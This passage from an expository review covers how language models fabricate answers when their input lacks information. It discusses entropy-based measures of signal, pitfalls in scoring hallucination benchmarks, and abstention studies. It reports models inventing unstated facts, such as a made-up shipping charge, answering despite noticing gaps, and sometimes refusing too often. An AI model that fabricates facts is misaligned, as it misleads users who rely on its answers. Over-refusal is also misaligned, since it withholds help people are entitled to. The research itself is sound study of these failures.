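Another problem is that the strength of a person's priors may not be a single trait. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) tested 82 healthy adults on several effects that predictive coding is supposed to explain. Participants looked at four ambiguous images that flip between two interpretations, such as a vase that can also be two faces. They searched for faces and letters in noise, and for hidden figures in photographs of clouds, woods and everyday objects. They also filled in questionnaires about hallucinations and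 delusional ideas.

People who scored high on one measure did not generally score high on the others, which they should have done if a single factor lay behind all this. The rates at which the four ambiguous images flipped correlated with one another (0.30 to 0.66) but had no positive correlation with any other measure. Finding figures in photographs correlated with delusional ideas (0.36), and the searches in noise did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

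Participants saw a face or letter in only about 10% of the pure-noise images, so Lhotka and colleagues had little to correlate. In the study described earlier, Liu and colleagues got more than three times that rate with the same images. They had told participants that half of the images contained a target, whereas Lhotka and colleagues said only that targets would be very hard to see. Other differences, such as the monitors, may have contributed, but we would expect such a gap if the instructions had created much of the prior.

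### What carries over to language models

The balance between prior and input seems to carry over to language models, at least roughly. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small models a question with a picture and a passage that contradicted each other, such as a picture of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They blurred the picture in steps and replaced more and more of the passage with random words. As one source got worse, the models' answers shifted gradually towards the other.

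The researchers also measured each model's preference with the picture alone, with the passage alone and with just the question. From these they predicted its preference when it had both sources:

preference = a × evidence from text + b × evidence from image + prior

All the terms are log-odds, and a and b are constants for how heavily a model weights each source. On examples and combinations of damage that the researchers had not used to set the constants, the formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that followed the more decisive source did much worse. If both sources are too damaged to favour either answer, the evidence terms drop to zero and only the prior is left, as it was for the pedestrian who couldn't see the car.

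*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) reports a similar result for nine models that estimated lengths, positions and distances. When the researchers blurred the images, the more accurate models generally shifted towards their priors, as Bayes' rule requires. GPT-5 Mini was an exception in one respect, because although it read a maze almost perfectly from a text description, it gave a picture of the maze too much weight when it had both. This error is the opposite of falling back on a prior too readily. Qwen3.5, one of the models that Barua and colleagues tested, also gave its prior less weight than Bayes' rule would.

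Neither study measured confabulation. Barua and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, so the models could not abstain, and they didn't vary the prior separately. Ma and colleagues told the models to return only a number and discarded badly formed replies, so they would presumably have discarded any reply that objected to a blurry image. The studies show which answer a model favours when evidence is weak, but not whether it would give that answer if it could decline.

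Several authors have compared hallucinations in people and machines directly. Nour and Nour (2017), in *Perceptual distortions and deceptions*, describe an image-recognition network at Google that found bananas in pure noise. They say this shows what happens when prior expectations get too much weight. But the engineers had set the network to find and enhance anything banana-like. Nour and Nour themselves point out that the network, unlike the brain, learned from labelled pictures, and that patients' hallucinations are often too bizarre for anyone to expect.

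Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, argues that brains and language models both fill gaps by prediction. He mentions Charles Bonnet syndrome and sensory deprivation, and suggests that hallucination may be an unavoidable feature of intelligence. He also lists differences, such as that people can check one sense against another or turn on a light. This theoretical paper reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to look for a resemblance but no evidence of one.

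The parallel calls for caution because "prediction" means different things in the two cases. In predictive coding, the brain compares each prediction with incoming signals and uses the error to correct the prediction within moments. A language model gets an error signal of this kind during training. When someone is using it, the token it picks is added to the text, and the model continues from there. If the token is "white", the rest of the reply treats the car as white. Barros notes that early mistakes can compound in this way.

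Language models also have no obvious counterpart to the rise in excitability. The network hallucinated only after many rounds of adjustment, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed during and between conversations. Ma and colleagues had to put the earlier trials into each new prompt to give the models any history. A long conversation can alter a model's behaviour, but only through the text the model is given.

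A third difference is that when a photo is missing, a language model still receives a readable question, while a person in the dark receives nothing comparable through the eyes. The question may suggest, like the instructions in the "White Christmas" experiment, that there is something to perceive.

### Predictions that experiments can test

If a model weighs input by its precision, its answers should move towards what it would say given only the question as the input gets worse. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) offers a way to measure this with an "uptake" score, the divergence between the probabilities a model gives its answer with and without a document. The score should fall towards zero as the document loses its signal. In a test on 200 examples, a combination of uptake and other signals separated made-up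 answers from faithful ones fairly well (0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Uptake alone can't identify confabulation, though, because it is also low when a document supports the answer the model would have given anyway. An experiment should therefore also track stated confidence, since a model that followed predictive coding would become less confident as its input got worse, while one that confabulates would not.

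The Charles Bonnet research suggests that noisy input should cause more fabrication than input that is plainly empty. A test on a model might compare a photo of static with no photo, or an irrelevant document with a blank page. If a missing photo causes just as much fabrication as static, the analogy fails on this point. More fabrication with static would fit the analogy, but it could also occur because a missing photo is easier for a model to detect.

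If a model's weights are fixed, the rate of fabrication in the first reply of a new conversation should stay the same however many times the experimenter repeats the test. If fabrication increases over a long conversation, the experimenter can replace the model's earlier inventions with neutral text and run the conversation again. If the increase disappears, it must have come from the model reading its own inventions, not from anything like rising excitability.

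## Measuring the information in an input and counting fabrications

Testing any of these predictions means giving a model less signal and checking whether it fabricates more. An experimenter therefore needs a way to measure signal and a way to count fabrications, including those that happen to be true.

### Signal as a drop in uncertainty

Section one defined an input without signal as one that leaves every answer exactly as probable as before. To say how much signal an input carries, we need a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy:

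H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of zero. Signal is then the amount by which the input reduces the entropy:

signal = I(A; X | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, X)

Here A is the answer, Q is the question and X is everything else in the input. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information. It is "conditional" because we start from what the question already reveals, for example, that the car is a New York taxi.

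In the forgotten photo example, 35% of cars are white, 25% black, 20% grey and 20% blue, so the entropy before seeing anything is 1.36 nats. A sharp photo removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 1.36 nats. A night-time photo that only separates pale cars (white or grey) from dark ones carries 0.69 nats, and a missing photo carries none. These are averages over many photos. A single photo can leave someone less sure than before, for instance if it shows what might be a white New York taxi, but the average information can't be negative.

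Nobody knows the exact probabilities for real photos, so it is easier to measure information using answers drawn at random. Suppose an experimenter randomly draws a four-digit door code. All 10,000 codes are equally likely, so the entropy is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. A document with the full code carries 9.21 nats of information about it, one with only the first two digits carries 4.61, and one with no digits carries zero, though all three can be the same length.

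Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, applied the same formula to the probabilities that models give their own answers, so that it describes the model instead of the world. They also scored single passages by how far each one shifts those probabilities, the same idea as Bhatt's uptake score. But a passage claiming that the capital of Slovenia is Oz can shift the probabilities a lot without carrying any signal about the real capital. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) measures the shift towards one chosen answer, which can be the right answer if the experimenter knows it.

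A model may also be unable to use the signal it gets. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is no help to anyone without the key. A simple measure of usable information for one question is

ln p(right answer | question, input) − ln p(right answer | question)

with both probabilities taken from the model. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, the value for a single question can be negative, which means that the model would have done better to ignore the input. If a model invents a number plate for a sharp photo that it can't decode, the signal was high but the usable information was close to zero. A good test should therefore report both.

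### Why length and relevance are poor substitutes

An input's length is much simpler to measure than its signal, but the two can be completely unrelated. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text and asked five small models for the code. With neutral padding, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format about rivers and other things, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

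Most of the loss of accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when the text contained no such statement, and 25% to 52% when it contained at least one. Codes for other things reduced accuracy only a little, although they looked just as relevant.

Liu explains the failures as competition for the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the output. Rival codes also remove signal, because someone who reads two codes for the river can't know which one the experimenter counts as correct. Even a perfect reader would have to divide its probability equally among the codes, giving a loss of ln 2 (0.69 nats) with one rival and ln 4 (1.39 nats) with three. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 and 2.48 nats in those two cases, so about half of its loss was unavoidable.

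Length can still affect performance for other reasons. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced distracting text with blank spaces, and performance still dropped by up to 20% with 30,000 spaces. Liu disputes some of the paper's other evidence, but also found that adding spaces cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a multiple-choice exam from 59% to 36%. Spaces add length without changing the signal, so an experimenter who lowers the signal by deleting text can't be sure whether the lost signal or the shorter length changed the answers.

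Prompt compression, which shortens prompts to save money, can remove information as it reduces length, so it is hard to tell which change causes more fabrication. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), every method increased hallucination. The paper identifies lost information as a primary trigger, but the prompts were also shorter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) separates the two better. It uses questions about the same test text at lengths of up to 512,000 tokens, covering both facts that the text contains and facts that it doesn't. For an absent fact, the length changes while the signal stays at zero.

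Relevance is no better as a measure. If the question is what colour the car in the photo is, a brochure listing the paint options for that model is highly relevant but contains almost no information about that particular car. Text can be on topic and still be insufficient context, meaning that it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Du and colleagues found that passages mentioning the subject of a question shifted models' answers more than passages that didn't, for at least 95% of the open-ended question types they tried. They had filled these passages with random claims, so a relevant passage without signal may well be more dangerous than an irrelevant one.

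### Answering less often, with less support

Once the signal is under control, the fabrication rate is the product of two factors:

P(fabrication) = P(answer) × P(unsupported | answer)

An "answer" here is any reply that states specific content as fact or as observed. Removing signal should raise the second factor, because the input will support fewer of the answers. But if the model detects that something is missing, it will also answer less often, which lowers the first factor.

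The table shows two imaginary models that each get 100 questions at three levels of signal. Both models have the same share of unsupported answers.

| Signal | Answers that are unsupported | Cautious model: answers | Cautious model: fabrications | Bold model: answers | Bold model: fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10% | 90 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Partial | 40% | 50 | 20 | 80 | 32 |
| None | 100% | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 |

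The bold model fabricates more as the signal disappears. The cautious model fabricates most with partial signal and least with none, so a reader who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that removing signal makes it safer.

When the input carries no signal and the model has no relevant knowledge of its own, any answer it gives is unsupported, so its fabrication rate equals its answer rate.

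We can split real figures from Kalai and colleagues in the same way, though they count wrong answers instead of unsupported ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no documents attached, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 76% of those wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% and got 54% of those wrong. Their error rates across all questions were therefore 75% and 26%. The models got almost the same number of questions right (24% and 22%), and the biggest reason for the gap in errors is that o4-mini answered about twice as many questions.

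The two factors also have a mathematical link to the amount of information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows that if there are m equally likely answers and the model has I nats of information about which is right, then

share wrong ≥ share answered − (I + ln 2) / ln m

For the door code, m is 10,000. If a model has no information but answers 80% of the time, at least 72.5% of its replies must be wrong. The actual share will be nearly 80%, because each guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Longer reasoning can't lower this limit, so the only ways to lower it are to give the model more information or have it answer less often.

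### Scoring traps

#### Correct guesses

Suppose the photos are missing and the bold model's 60 answers are all "white". If 35% of the cars are white, 21 of the answers will be right and 39 wrong. Counting errors would give 39 fabrications, when there were 60. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for abstaining, so it would even credit the model for its 21 lucky guesses. One remedy is to ask for things that are nearly impossible to guess, like the door code. Another is to count any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained, as *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) does.

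#### Knowledge the model already has

The second remedy fails if the model can answer correctly without the input. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a test of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with no supporting text. The test counts every answer as a hallucination, although a model could answer many of the questions correctly from general knowledge. The paper fairly presents this as a test of whether models abstain when told to, but the result does not measure how often they fabricate.

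An experimenter can first ask each question without the document and drop those the model answers correctly. Asking about invented subjects is safer. Half of the people, places and other entities in Du and colleagues' experiments were fictitious, and *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist. A model can also fabricate the source of something it already knows. For example, it might correctly say that Paris is the capital of France but falsely claim that it found this in the attached lease.

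#### Hedged answers

A hedged answer such as "It might be white, but I'm not sure" is difficult to score. Under SimpleQA's original rules, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), a wrong answer counts as wrong even if it is hedged. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) adds a rule that a reply listing several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so "white, black or grey" would not be penalized.

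A hedged claim can still be a fabrication. If the photo is missing, "The car in the photo looks white, though the light is poor" is fabricated, because the hedge is only about the light and the output still describes a car in the photo.

How scorers treat hedges can affect comparisons between models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that was theoretically impossible or relied on things that don't exist. The two oldest models hedged 4% of their hallucinations, while the three models that hallucinated least hedged 29% of theirs. Counting hedged replies as abstentions would therefore favor the models that already hallucinate least. A separate category for hedged replies seems best.

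#### Mistakes by the judge

Large tests usually rely on another language model to grade the replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how the judge's mistakes distort the result. In their main example, the judge accepts 30% of bad replies and rejects 10% of good ones. If the bad replies are fabrications, then

measured rate = 0.7 × true rate + 0.1 × (1 − true rate)

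With no signal, the cautious model's true rate of 5% would come out as 13%, and the bold model's 60% as 46%. The judge would shrink a gap of 55 points to 33. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1)

To use it, the experimenter needs to know the judge's error rates, so people have to grade a sample of the same replies. In one case with error rates like these, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-graded replies to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points.

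*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same mistakes with every model, and notes that even a modest leftover bias can reverse a close result. The same caution should apply across levels of signal, because a judge can check a reply against a full document but has nothing to check it against when the page is blank. Human graders should therefore grade a sample of replies at each level.

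A simpler question can also make the judge more reliable. PhantomBench asked its judge only whether a reply abstained, and on 120 replies the judge agreed with four human graders about as well as they agreed with one another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages three grades for each reply and lets the judge answer "unknown". *MedMemoryBench* (2026) uses no judge for this step and instead searches for typical refusal phrases. This takes little compute, but it could miss an unusual refusal or mistake "the scan was not found, but the dose is 5 mg" for one.

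#### The denominator

Even when everyone agrees on the grades, the same replies can produce very different rates. With the photos missing, the bold model abstained 40 times, guessed right 21 times and guessed wrong 39 times.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 39 / 100 | 39% |
| Wrong answers among replies that were not correct | 39 / 79 | 49% |
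| Answers among all questions | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Wrong answers among answers | 39 / 60 | 65% |

PhantomBench reports the share of questions that get an answer. MedMemoryBench uses all replies that were not correct as its denominator. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-English models, uses the same denominator but reports the share of those replies that were abstentions.

Dividing wrong answers by all replies that aren't correct, including refusals, shows what a model does when it doesn't know, but it can rank models strangely. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on the other ten gets a hallucination rate of 100%, the worst possible. A model that knows none of the answers, guesses wrongly on 50 and declines the rest gets 50%, even though it fabricates five times as often.

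A model can also achieve a low fabrication rate by refusing too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. To distinguish warranted refusals from unwarranted ones, a test needs questions that the input does answer, in the same format as those it doesn't. The experimenter should publish the number of right, wrong, hedged and declined replies at each level of signal, so readers can calculate the rates they want.

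### Four passages, up to three of them useful

*Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Chlon, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides the most direct test of how fabrication responds to signal. Each question came with exactly four short passages, so the prompt stayed roughly the same length while the signal changed. Chlon and colleagues chose at random whether zero, one, two or three of the passages supported the answer. The rest did not contain the answer and were typically on a related topic. The order of the passages was also partly random.

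As the number of supporting passages increased from zero to three, the share of questions the model answered rose by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy by 45.6 points. Hallucinations, which Chlon and colleagues count only among answered questions, fell by 17.6 points.

Both factors therefore moved as in the table of imaginary models. With less support, the model answered less often, but a larger share of its answers were wrong. If accuracy means the share of all questions answered correctly, adding support increased correct answers by 45.6 points and all answers by 37.5, so wrong answers fell by 8.1 points as a share of all questions. Removing the support would then have increased errors overall, but by less than half of the 17.6 points.

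Chlon and colleagues also estimated the effect per nat by fitting a straight line. The slope was 0.127, meaning that the hallucination rate fell by 12.7 percentage points per nat. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.110.

These nats essentially measure the model's surprise at the right answer, −ln p(right answer), averaged over several orderings of the passages, not signal as defined above. More support should make the right answer less surprising, and the conference version does give a correlation of −0.80 between support and surprise. The earlier preprint gives +0.80 and describes the measure as rising by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage. The minus sign makes more sense, and with it the slope means that hallucination falls by 12.7 points for each nat of surprise removed. Three supporting passages would remove about 1.1 nats, for a predicted fall of 14 points. The actual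 fall was 17.6 points, so the straight line is only a rough summary.

Because Chlon and colleagues assigned the passages at random, the experiment is good evidence that supporting passages reduce wrong answers, but it is weaker evidence about fabrication. The questions had two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time, and those correct guesses don't count as hallucinations. The test probably misses the most fabrications when there is no support. Many questions came from public collections based on Wikipedia, so a model may have been able to answer some of them without the passages. For part of the data, a passage counted as support if it contained the words of the answer, even though such a passage doesn't always support the answer.

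Chlon and colleagues do not report the main model's name, the number of questions, or a confidence interval for the slope in this experiment. In the lay summary of *Predictable Compression Failures*, they say they aim to make checkable decisions more reliable, not to solve all hallucination in open-ended text.

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on how hallucination is defined. In a separate test of 528 questions in the same paper, a fine-tuned model had a hallucination rate near zero, but only 80.5% of its attempted answers were right. Almost one in five of those answers was therefore wrong without counting as a hallucination.

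### Bits to trust

Chlon and colleagues also calculate how much information a model needs before it can reach a given level of confidence. They call this "bits to trust", although they measure it in nats. If the model starts by giving an answer probability q and the target is p, then

bits to trust = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Suppose a model gives the claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin a probability of 0.30, and a doctor wants 0.95 before relying on it. The first term is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.30), or 1.095. The second is 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.70), or −0.132. The total is 0.96 nats, somewhat more than the information in one fair coin toss. The model would need 1.99 nats if it started from 0.10, and 3.52 if it started from 0.02. An unlikely answer needs much stronger evidence, which is why Chlon and colleagues expect hallucinations when information about rare facts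 is missing.

The formula gives a minimum, which they use in a rule for when a model should answer or abstain. But the formula measures only the change in the model's confidence. Another patient's record, attached by mistake, could supply the same 0.96 nats and leave the model 95% sure of an allergy that this patient doesn't have.

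## Prompts that name no topic or leave out a needed fact

The simplest way to remove the signal from a prompt is to leave out the topic. In the experiment described in section one, Kwon and Zou used 36 openings in six styles, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and "This article presents,". Sixteen models from four families each wrote 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens, 256,000 in total. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled every text by subject. On a sample, its labels matched those of Claude and Gemini about three quarters of the time, and the overall pattern was the same.

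### Default topics

The most common subjects varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models produced the most literature (9.1%). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training data contained many exams.

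When the researchers split the openings into two random halves, both halves led to much the same topics, so the preferences don't come from a few odd openings. The style of an opening mattered a little. Medicine and biology came up more often after openings like "This article presents," presumably because these suggest a scientific paper. Even an opening that names no topic can carry some signal about what kind of text should follow.

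About 6.8% of the texts became repetitive, meaning that a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Over 96% of these loops continued until the model hit the length limit. They started late, on average about 3,000 characters in for DeepSeek and 6,900 for GPT-OSS, when the model's input already included pages of its own output.

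Doane's students saw simple patterns before whole scenes. The models roughly reversed this order, starting with coherent stories and programs and sometimes ending up repeating a web link.

### Whether this counts as fabrication

Most of this text isn't fabrication by the definition used here, because short stories and exam questions don't state anything as fact. The formula for signal doesn't apply, because it measures information about the answer to a question, and nobody had asked one.

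Some of the output comes closer to confabulation. A text that starts "This article presents," can go on to report medical findings that nobody made, though Kwon and Zou did not check whether such statements were true. Some of Llama's loops repeated an invitation to follow someone on Facebook. Many of the links in the outputs did not work, but one text contained links to real personal accounts. DeepSeek produced a maths question labelled as from a human, with a solution labelled as from GPT. The model had either memorised this from its training data or invented a source.

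Without chat formatting, though, the model was only continuing a document, as it was trained to do in pretraining. The experiment is therefore more like Gosselin and Schyns's search for the letter S in noise. It shows what the models generate by default, but it doesn't measure how often they confabulate.

The control is more informative. With chat formatting, the same models often responded to the same openings by asking the user a question, so a lack of signal can't be enough on its own to make a model invent things. Kwon and Zou mention this only in a remark and give no count, so we don't know how often it happened.

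Chat formatting also makes a model's responses less varied. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. With the formatting, nearly all the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect or a currency.

*From Simulation to Enaction* found that post-trained models settle on a favourite when asked to think of a food, and it gives evidence that they do so before writing the first word. The researchers forced some replies to begin with another topic, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model was then less certain about how to continue than when the user had asked about haggis. The pretrained version showed the opposite pattern, as if it had taken its topic from the forced words.

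In another test, the researchers let Llama-3.1-70B write about a food of its choice. They then replaced its stored representation of the request with its representation of a request to describe haggis, and the model wrongly reported that someone else had written the start of its answer. The model appears to store its choice along with the request and check its answer against that choice.

A user who asks a model to think of a food wants it to choose one, so a model that answers "pizza" isn't making up a fact. If models fill in a missing price or dose in the same way, they will tend to give the same made-up value each time, and asking again won't reveal that it is made up. The paper tested only prompts that let the model choose, so this is still a guess.

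### Questions that should not get an answer

Outside the laboratory, people more often ask a question that leaves out a fact the answer depends on than send a model only a comma. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sort the reasons for abstaining into six groups. The examples in this table are made up, except the one about the dog.

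| Category | Why the model should hold back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How many fish were in the Thames at noon yesterday? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein refuse his Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
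| Underspecified context | A needed fact is missing | How much prednisone should the dog get? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | How long does it take to get there? |

A model that answers the question about meat with a firm "yes" is too definite, but it hasn't fabricated anything, so the overall score isn't a fabrication rate. Underspecified context is the closest match to a missing signal.

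Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how often they abstained when they should have. A reply counted as abstention even if it only added a caveat or answered part of the question. Abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. A small Llama model judged the replies and was correct on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models may not mean much.

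The most surprising result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, while its abstention stayed the same or got worse. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

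Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example replies and on people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except when the context was underspecified. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made abstention worse. The researchers suspect that such rewards push models towards definite answers.

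### One sum with a number missing

Here is a typical school problem: "Maya buys 4 notebooks at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get?" The answer is 20 − 4 × 3, or £8. If we delete the price and call it p, all we can say is

change = 20 − 4p

Suppose each notebook is equally likely to cost £1, £2, £3, £4 or £5. The change is then £16, £12, £8, £4 or nothing, and each of these guesses has a one in five chance of being right. The deleted price carried ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of signal, which is the entropy of the five equally likely prices. A model that answers "£8" has made up a price, even if the notebooks did cost £3. A good reply would say that the price is missing and perhaps give the formula for the change.

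Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of three well-known tests by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a shopper buying notebooks with a £20 note would be reduced to "How much change does she get?", which is obviously incomplete. *QuestBench* (2025) includes GSM-Q, a set of school maths problems with a single quantity removed. With only one quantity missing, the same problem would still mention the shopper, the notebooks and the £20 note, and would look complete at a glance. If models fabricate most when the input still looks like evidence, removing one quantity should cause more fabrication than removing everything before the question. Running the same models on both versions of the same problems would test this directly.

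*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model made up a quantity. The problem was to find how much a shopper would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement. The model's reasoning included a $9.99 shipping and handling charge that was not in the problem, and its final answer was 6.

That number may have come partly from the model's training data. The unanswerable problems in this study are altered versions of published competition problems, and the training data could include the originals. The number would still be a fabrication, because the model presented the charge as part of the advertisement it had been given. But a test that uses newly written problems might produce fewer such fabrications.

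### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues observed that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. Liu and colleagues examined this more closely in five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Even so, the weakest model abstained on 17% of the unanswerable competition problems, and the best on 54%. On an easier set of school problems, abstention rates ranged from 31% to 82%.

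When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing details or reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens. Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in these cases at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The model answered "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the circular cases and in a notable share of those that ended in an invented answer.

At each stopping point, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had already told the models that the question was unanswerable. A model might well find fault with an answerable problem if asked what is wrong with it. Orne would have wanted the same request made about answerable problems as a control.

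In another test, which avoided leading questions, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only the model's internal activity while it reasoned. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Information about whether a problem was answerable was therefore present in some form, though the model may not have been using it.

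In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge to check whether each model's reasoning identified missing information, and separately counted how often the model abstained in its final answer. Before any special training, two open models abstained on 21.1% and 18.6% of underspecified questions. The table shows the same models after training on questions with missing premises.

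| Share of underspecified questions | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognised the gap | 77.8% | 64.7% |
| Model abstained | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| Recognised the gap but answered (at least) | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Did not recognise the gap | 22.2% | 35.3% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. These models sometimes answered even after detecting that information was missing, but they probably failed more often because they hadn't detected the gap. "Erring knowingly" describes only some of the errors, at least in models that have had this training.

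QuestBench suggests that whether a model notices a missing fact also depends on the kind of problem. It tests whether a model can identify the right question to ask to get that fact. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of the school maths problems, but only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally well on the maths problems but chose the right question for only 8% of the planning problems. A model that can't work out which fact is missing from a planning problem is unlikely to abstain for the right reason.

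#### How people do on the same questions

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave questions from both benchmarks to people as well as models. The 83 people whose answers they analysed did better than chance at identifying unanswerable questions, but were more accurate on answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the people did.

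The people had an easier task, however, because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then clicked either "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". The models' prompt mentioned that information might be missing, but the models had to point this out on their own.

The comparison among models doesn't have this problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning version and an ordinary chat version. The chat versions did better on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, though four of the six pairs accounted for most of the difference. The reasoning versions did worse on the questions that called for abstention. These results support AbstentionBench's finding, using different models.

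Reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their working, then carried on. Their working was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while people spent about the same time on both. The extra working may do harm because a model can try out an assumption, such as a price of £3, and later treat it as if the problem had stated it.

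### Answering a different question

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) describe these errors another way in *Answering the Wrong Question*, suggesting that the model first turns the user's question into its own version and then answers that. In Maya's case, "£8" is a correct answer to "How much change does she get if the notebooks cost £3?", so the mistake happened before any arithmetic.

They extend this to the other categories. If a question has a false premise, the model answers as if the premise were true or as if the user had asked a slightly different question. If a question is subjective, it may answer with what most people think.

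The account leads to a test, which they call trace inversion:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A language model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
3. Three methods compare this with the original question and vote on whether they match. If they don't, the system abstains.

For Maya, the reconstructed question would contain a price of £3 that the original lacks. Across four models and nine datasets, trace inversion made better decisions about when to abstain than five other methods in 33 of 36 cases. On a set of maths problems, some of them unanswerable, it was right 77.8% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 61.4% for the best alternative.

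The method is clever and probably works best for this kind of gap, where the invented fact has to appear in the model's reasoning. It is less clear that the method explains the error, because any process that puts a made-up price into the reasoning would lead to a reconstructed question with that price in it, whether the model misread the question or understood it and guessed. Misreading is also a poor explanation for some errors, since a model can correctly restate a history question and still give the wrong date. Most of the nine datasets contain only questions with a definite answer, so much of the test measures how well the method catches ordinary mistakes.

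### Models from late 2026

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the later studies of reasoning mostly used small open models. Results for the large models of 2026 are better but uneven.

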